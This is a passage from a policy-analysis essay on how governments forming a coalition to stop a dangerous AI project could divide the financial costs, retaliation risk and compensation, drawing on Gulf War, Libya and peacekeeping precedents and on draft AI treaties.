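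### A ledger of costs

The table shows who would bear each cost if governments made no agreement about sharing it.

| Cost | What it includes | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Years of watching projects, and a search afterwards for surviving copies | The few states with agencies able to do it |
| The operation | Cyber operations, or weapons, fuel and extra pay | The state that acts |
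| Lost computing | Buildings, chips, data and months of use | Owners, investors and customers |
| Chip restrictions | Lost sales and the work of enforcement | Chipmakers and the states where they operate |
| Retaliation | Attacks on people, bases, companies and networks | Whoever the target can reach |
| Harm to third parties | Failures of banking, payments and other services | The victims, unless someone compensates them |

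Intelligence would be the hardest of these costs to charge to anyone else. Most of it is not an incremental cost in GAO's sense, because the agencies would spend the money even if they never found a dangerous project. A state that shared its findings could not easily prove what they had cost without revealing how it got them.

Restrictions on chips would reduce trade for the states enforcing them, as the 1990 embargo did, but the losses would fall on a few firms in rich places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. These places could absorb lost sales better than Jordan could, but they would also be obvious targets for retaliation, and China could easily reach Taiwan.

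Retaliation can fall on states that took no part in the attack. Iran struck data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates, which had not bombed it, because it could reach them. In the spring the Revolutionary Guards also threatened Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia. If the target had nuclear weapons, the possible losses would be too large for any fund to cover, and any estimate of them would mean little.

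After an attack on an AI project, third parties would have even less chance of compensation than they had after the Gulf War, when the Security Council could draw on Iraq's oil income. A company whose data centres had just been wrecked might have no income left to seize. The coalition would also have struck first, so a bank that lost its data might reasonably claim compensation from the coalition rather than from the target. If the attack was covert, the bank might never learn who carried it out.

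### Which states could do it?

The Libya campaign depended on tanker and surveillance aircraft. Coercing an AI project would instead require intelligence about what it was doing, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, control over the chip supply, and long-range weapons for a physical attack.

Control of chips is the easiest of these to trace. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, and that a few suppliers provide the memory and machines those factories need. The United States has great influence over who may buy the chips, and the Emirates spent years persuading American officials to let them have the best ones. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are also in the supply chain, so they could contribute a great deal to a coalition without sending troops. But a ban on sales works slowly and doesn't affect chips that a project already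 has, and smuggling can weaken it.

Intelligence and cyber capabilities are harder to compare because governments hide them. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the precedent of Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. It is widely believed to be the work of the United States and Israel, which both have unusually strong intelligence services. Many governments can probably break into a company's network, but far fewer could follow a secret project for years and judge when it was becoming dangerous.

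Which countries could carry out a long-range strike on an AI project depends on where the project is. Iran used cheap drones to reach data centres less than 200 miles from its coast, and dozens of countries could do something similar to a neighbour. Only a few states, including the United States, Russia and China, could be confident of hitting a site deep inside a large country with good air defences.

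The United States is probably the only country strong in all four enablers. China has the intelligence services, hackers and missiles, but it still depends on foreign technology for the most advanced chips. A coalition against a Chinese project would therefore depend on the United States even more than the Europeans did in Libya. If the project were American, the coalition would lack the country that usually supplies the enablers, and its members in the chip supply chain would mostly be states that rely on American protection.

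## Which ways of dividing those costs and risks do the precedents support?

AI researchers have discussed sharing costs, but mostly for purposes other than coercion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists cost-sharing among the advantages of bringing allies into an American-led project to build advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to attract states to an AI treaty by sharing technology with them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how rivals could disable a project, but in their chapter on deterrence they don't divide the cost among those rivals. Anyone who wants a rule for a coalition against an AI project therefore has to infer one from the military cases, and that inference is more reliable for dividing costs than for dividing risks.

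The cases support using a mixture of methods to divide the financial costs. States can pay for their own forces when an operation is small. For a large one, fixed pledges from governments that need either the result or the coalition leader's protection have the best record. Billing governments afterwards has the worst record. A formula based on wealth suits steady costs such as inspections.

### Five rules

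| Rule | Main precedent | Why it worked or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries pay into a fund | Gulf War, 1991 | Kuwait and Saudi Arabia needed the result, and the large donors all relied on American protection |
| States pay by wealth | UN peacekeeping, including East Timor from 2000 | Members had accepted the obligation long before the mission |
| Costs lie where they fall | Kosovo, 1999, and Libya, 2011 | The willing states could afford their own forces, and the United States had the enablers |
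| The leader pays and bills later | Iran war, 2026 | The Gulf states had agreed neither to the war nor to a price |
| The target pays | Iraq's compensation for invading Kuwait | The UN Security Council controlled Iraq's oil income |

A fund works best when the beneficiaries can't deny that they benefit, as Kuwait couldn't when Iraq was occupying it. If a dangerous AI system threatened everyone, no state would stand out as a beneficiary, and each would have a reason to play down its own interest.

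A formula based on wealth avoids that argument. The UN charges its members for peacekeeping on a scale that depends mainly on national income, with a surcharge for the permanent members of the Security Council. But members often pay late, and no government has bound itself to a standing formula for paying for a large war. NATO's shared budgets paid for very little of the Libya campaign.

The quickest rule is for each state to cover its own costs, but then states that stay out pay little, and the danger falls on those willing to accept it, as it did in Afghanistan.

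Paying first and collecting later can work if the leading country asks its partners early and they pledge fixed sums, as they did in the Gulf War. Trump's demand in November 2026 met neither condition.

Iraq paid for the damage it had done but never for the coalition's forces. An AI project would have less to pay with, unless the coalition took its chips. At the prices in the previous section, the equipment in a one-gigawatt data centre is worth about $38 billion. A coalition that seized this equipment instead of bombing it could sell it to compensate the victims. The buyer would have to be a data centre under inspection, or the sale would recreate the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the seizure of chip clusters among the measures that its draft treaty would allow, but does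 not link seizure to compensation.

### Four states and one bill

Suppose four states stop an AI project at an incremental cost of $10 billion. One state, the enforcer, supplies the hackers and missiles. A rich state refuses to fight, a neighbour of the target lends its bases, and a poor state sends a small contingent. The figures below are invented and in billions of dollars.

| | Annual income | Benefit from stopping the project | Spending on its own part |
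|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | 10,000 | 40 | 8.2 |
| Rich state | 7,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Neighbour | 2,400 | 25 | 1.6 |
| Poor state | 600 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 20,000 | 100 | 10.0 |

Under the "leader pays and bills later" rule, the enforcer first covers everyone's spending, then charges the other three the full $10 billion in proportion to their income. The table has two columns for this rule, one for the outcome if they pay and one for the outcome if they don't.

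| | Fund, by benefit | By wealth | Where costs fall | Billed later, all pay | Billed later, none pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | 4.0 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Rich state | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Neighbour | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Poor state | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

The enforcer does better with the fund than with a later bill unless it expects to collect more than 60 percent of what it charges. That expectation would be optimistic after a war its partners didn't choose.

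The rich state gains $30 billion from the operation, so $3 billion would be worth paying if the operation depended on it. But the enforcer gains $40 billion and would act even if it had to pay for everything. Knowing this, the rich state can keep its money. To collect, the enforcer needs something other than the operation that it can withhold, which in 1991 was American protection.

### Adding the danger

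Now suppose the target may retaliate. The neighbour is within range of its drones and has a one in four chance of suffering $40 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. The enforcer's expected loss from attacks on its bases and networks is $2 billion. Expected losses from cyberattacks are $1 billion for the rich state and $0.2 billion for the poor one. The next table adds these losses to each state's payments.

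| | Fund, by benefit | By wealth | Where costs fall | Billed later, all pay | Billed later, none pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | 6.0 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Rich state | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Neighbour | 12.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Poor state | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The neighbour was never the largest payer, but it now carries the largest burden in every column except the last. In the last column, it still expects to lose 0.42 percent of its annual income, against 0.12 percent for the enforcer. Changing the payment rule moves the neighbour's burden by at most $2.5 billion, so a coalition that argued only about the $10 billion bill would neglect the larger problem of who bears the risk.

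The ranking depends on a guess about how likely retaliation is, and the costs compared here exclude deaths. If each state bears its own costs, the neighbour's burden in dollars exceeds the enforcer's only when the chance of an attack on the neighbour is above about 21 percent. Relative to income, the neighbour's burden is larger once that chance is just over 2 percent.

An average also hides the fact that the neighbour would suffer either no damage or $40 billion of it. Private insurers probably wouldn't help, given how sharply they cut war cover in the Gulf in 2026. The four governments could instead promise to share the cost of the damage according to their wealth. If the attack came, the enforcer would pay $20 billion, the rich state $14 billion, the neighbour $4.8 billion and the poor state $1.2 billion. If each state otherwise bears its own costs, this promise cuts the neighbour's expected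 burden from $11.6 billion to $2.8 billion and raises the rich state's from $1 billion to $4.5 billion.

A guarantee of this kind might suit a government like Japan's in 1990. The country that gives it takes on a real financial risk but doesn't have to send soldiers or pay for weapons.

### What should the partners settle in advance?

Written pledges would have avoided much of the trouble of 1991. Japan and the United States misunderstood each other over both of Japan's pledges. Besides the argument about the $9 billion, GAO records a smaller one about the money for 1990. Japan had kept $100 million in reserve, and American officials assumed they would get $80 million of it, because they had been getting about four fifths of the rest, but they received only $20 million.

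A useful pledge would specify the recipients, currency, payment dates and maximum amount. It would also require cash in place of promised goods if the operation ended before anyone needed them. That requirement would have settled what South Korea owed.

Governments may refuse to sign so far ahead. The UN Charter provides for agreements to put national forces at the Security Council's disposal, but *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that no state has concluded one. Promising money should be easier than promising soldiers, because a government can cap the amount. But a ready supply of money could make an attack too tempting. One safeguard is to hold the money in an account from which only a legislature can release it, like the one Congress created in 1990.

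The partners also need to agree on what counts as a cost. Incremental cost is the fairest basis if they fix the peacetime baseline beforehand and, from the first day, record the extra spending separately, which American units did not do in 1990. Pledges should be in the currency in which the enforcer will spend most of the money, so that they don't lose value if the contributor's currency falls, as the yen did in 1991.

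Audits are worth their small cost. GAO checked 172 of the 279 transactions in the Defense Cooperation Account's first year and found that the Pentagon had handled the cash properly. It also found mistakes in the valuation of donated goods. The Army had counted $9.5 million of refrigerator vans as donated when an American headquarters had paid for them, and the Marine Corps had left out $432,000 of Saudi water and medical support. But GAO worked for the legislature of the country that received the money, so donors to an AI coalition could reasonably ask for auditors of their own.

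Compensation for exposed states should come from money the coalition has already collected. In 1991 donors paid the United States faster than they paid the countries hurt by the embargo, and a poor neighbouring state with damaged power stations could not wait as long for money as the Pentagon could.

The hardest choice is how much say to give the payers. Japan had none in 1991, while NATO's members had enough in 1999 to slow the bombing. A compromise would let payers vote on the aim, the spending limit and the conditions for stopping, and leave the targets to the states doing the fighting. Scher and colleagues would already require a state that uses force to publish a statement of what it is attacking and when it will stop. A coalition could release the money in instalments, each dependent on the enforcer keeping to that statement. (Their draft has no such link, so this is an inference from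 how Congress controlled the Gulf War money.)

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats joint decision-making as a disadvantage of including allies. A leader that wants to act quickly would agree, but it may have to accept joint decisions if it also wants its allies' money.

### How far does the comparison hold?

The main targets in the precedents, Iraq, Yugoslavia, Libya and Iran, had no nuclear weapons, so the precedents are a limited guide to coercing an AI project in China or the United States. In the four-state example, a 1 percent chance of a nuclear exchange costing $10 trillion would add $100 billion to the expected losses, ten times the $10 billion cost of the operation. How the states divided that $10 billion would matter little by comparison.

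Supporters of deterrence can reply that states should use milder measures like off-switches against such a target. The target has to consent to the switches before the crisis, so they don't work against a government that has already refused. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest switches that several states control jointly, and Scher and colleagues mention devices inside chip clusters that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. The costs would be equipment, inspection and lost computing, which governments can divide by formula.

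The enforcer may also have its own AI project. If the United States wrecked a rival AI project, American companies could gain customers and time, and allies who paid for the attack would be helping those companies. Even a donation restricted to fuel or compensation would free the enforcer's own money for its AI project. In 1991, by contrast, American companies didn't stand to take Iraq's place in an industry that might decide the balance of power.

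The fund can count this commercial gain as a benefit. If the enforcer's companies gained $20 billion in the example, its total benefit would rise to $60 billion out of $120 billion, and its share of the bill would rise from $4 billion to $5 billion. To remove the other states' fear of being dominated, the enforcer would also have to accept the limits it imposes on them. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans large training runs in every member state, including the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve medium-sized runs in writing.

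Governments also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. Everyone could see that Iraq had occupied Kuwait, whereas a coalition against an AI project would have to act on a prediction. A government that doubts the prediction will see no value in the result, so it won't contribute to the fund.

Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Even a sceptical government could then agree on whether a project had broken the rule. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they set the limit slightly below the amount used for some leading models of 2025. A government might accept the limit as a basis for inspections but still refuse to pay for an attack on a project that exceeded it.

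States could also try cheaper steps first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors who find ambiguous signs could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand a temporary pause or impose partial penalties. States that disagreed about the danger might still share the cost of finding out more.

Covert action makes most of these arrangements harder. A state that secretly sabotages a data centre can't send its partners an itemised bill or open its accounts to the public. Its partners might also suffer retaliation for an operation they didn't know about. They could pay a fixed annual sum towards intelligence, which would reveal little about any single operation. A guarantee could cover damage from retaliation without requiring victims to prove who carried out the attack. Auditors with security clearance could check both arrangements in private, though the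 public would have to trust them.

Finally, companies own most of the chips and buildings, and a cloud provider may have rented its computers to a dangerous project without knowing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an open problem how to tell whether the provider or the customer is to blame, and whether a government is behind them. It suggests requiring providers and host governments to report violations, since they are likely to notice problems before international inspectors do. A coalition could base compensation on the same duty, paying an owner that had reported its customer but not one that had kept quiet.

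*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation for harm caused by AI systems can leave taxpayers with the losses and companies with the profits. It adds that full state backing has more support where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. The paper is not about attacks on AI systems, but by analogy, the case for paying owners from public funds is strong for a bank that loses its records in an attack by governments, and weak for investors who knew they were funding a project that other states might destroy.

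### A US-China agreement with allies on both sides

Barnett and Scher leave open how states could move from threatening sabotage to an agreement, but mention credible promises of non-aggression and shared benefits as possible ways. An agreement between the United States and China would put the two states best able to retaliate on the same side, at least while it lasted. Barnett thinks each could bring in its allies. They would need to, because Scher and colleagues expect a halt by the two countries alone to hold only until the next competitor caught up, probably within a couple of years.

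In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its members pay the regular budget on a scale they set. At first the United States and China would be the only members, and each would have a veto. Because the paying members also govern, none would be in Japan's position of paying without a vote. The regular budget would also give inspectors a steadier income than the UN inspectors in Iraq had in 1993. But the budget clause and the article on military action don't cover who would pay for an attack or who would compensate a neighbour hit in retaliation.

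Judging by the Gulf War's two chains of command, each leader would most likely deal with its own partners. The United States has rich allies that are used to contributing. China's closest partners are mostly poorer, so it might have to pay them to take part, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. If the two leaders split the central budget equally, China could then end up with the larger net cost, and it might ask to pay a smaller share to compensate.

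Allies outside the Council could have grounds for complaint, because they would have no vote even if the Council invited them to its discussions and showed them sensitive information. Taiwan's position would be especially awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest it could follow the rules without signing the agreement, as it does with the treaty on nuclear weapons, but its chipmakers might then lose sales under rules its government had no formal part in making.

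The draft agreement would reduce the danger of retaliation among its members, because they promise not to punish one another for a measured use of force. A state outside the agreement has made no such promise, so its neighbours would still need a guarantee.

Enforcement would be weakest against the United States and China. The Council can order an inspection of a suspicious site only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Members could still attack without the Council's approval, but that would again mean threatening a nuclear power. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own projects would probably be willing to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible if the violator is a small state, but much less plausible for American allies if the violator is the United States. Japan, for example, could hardly help pay for an attack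 on an American data centre while American troops were defending Japan.
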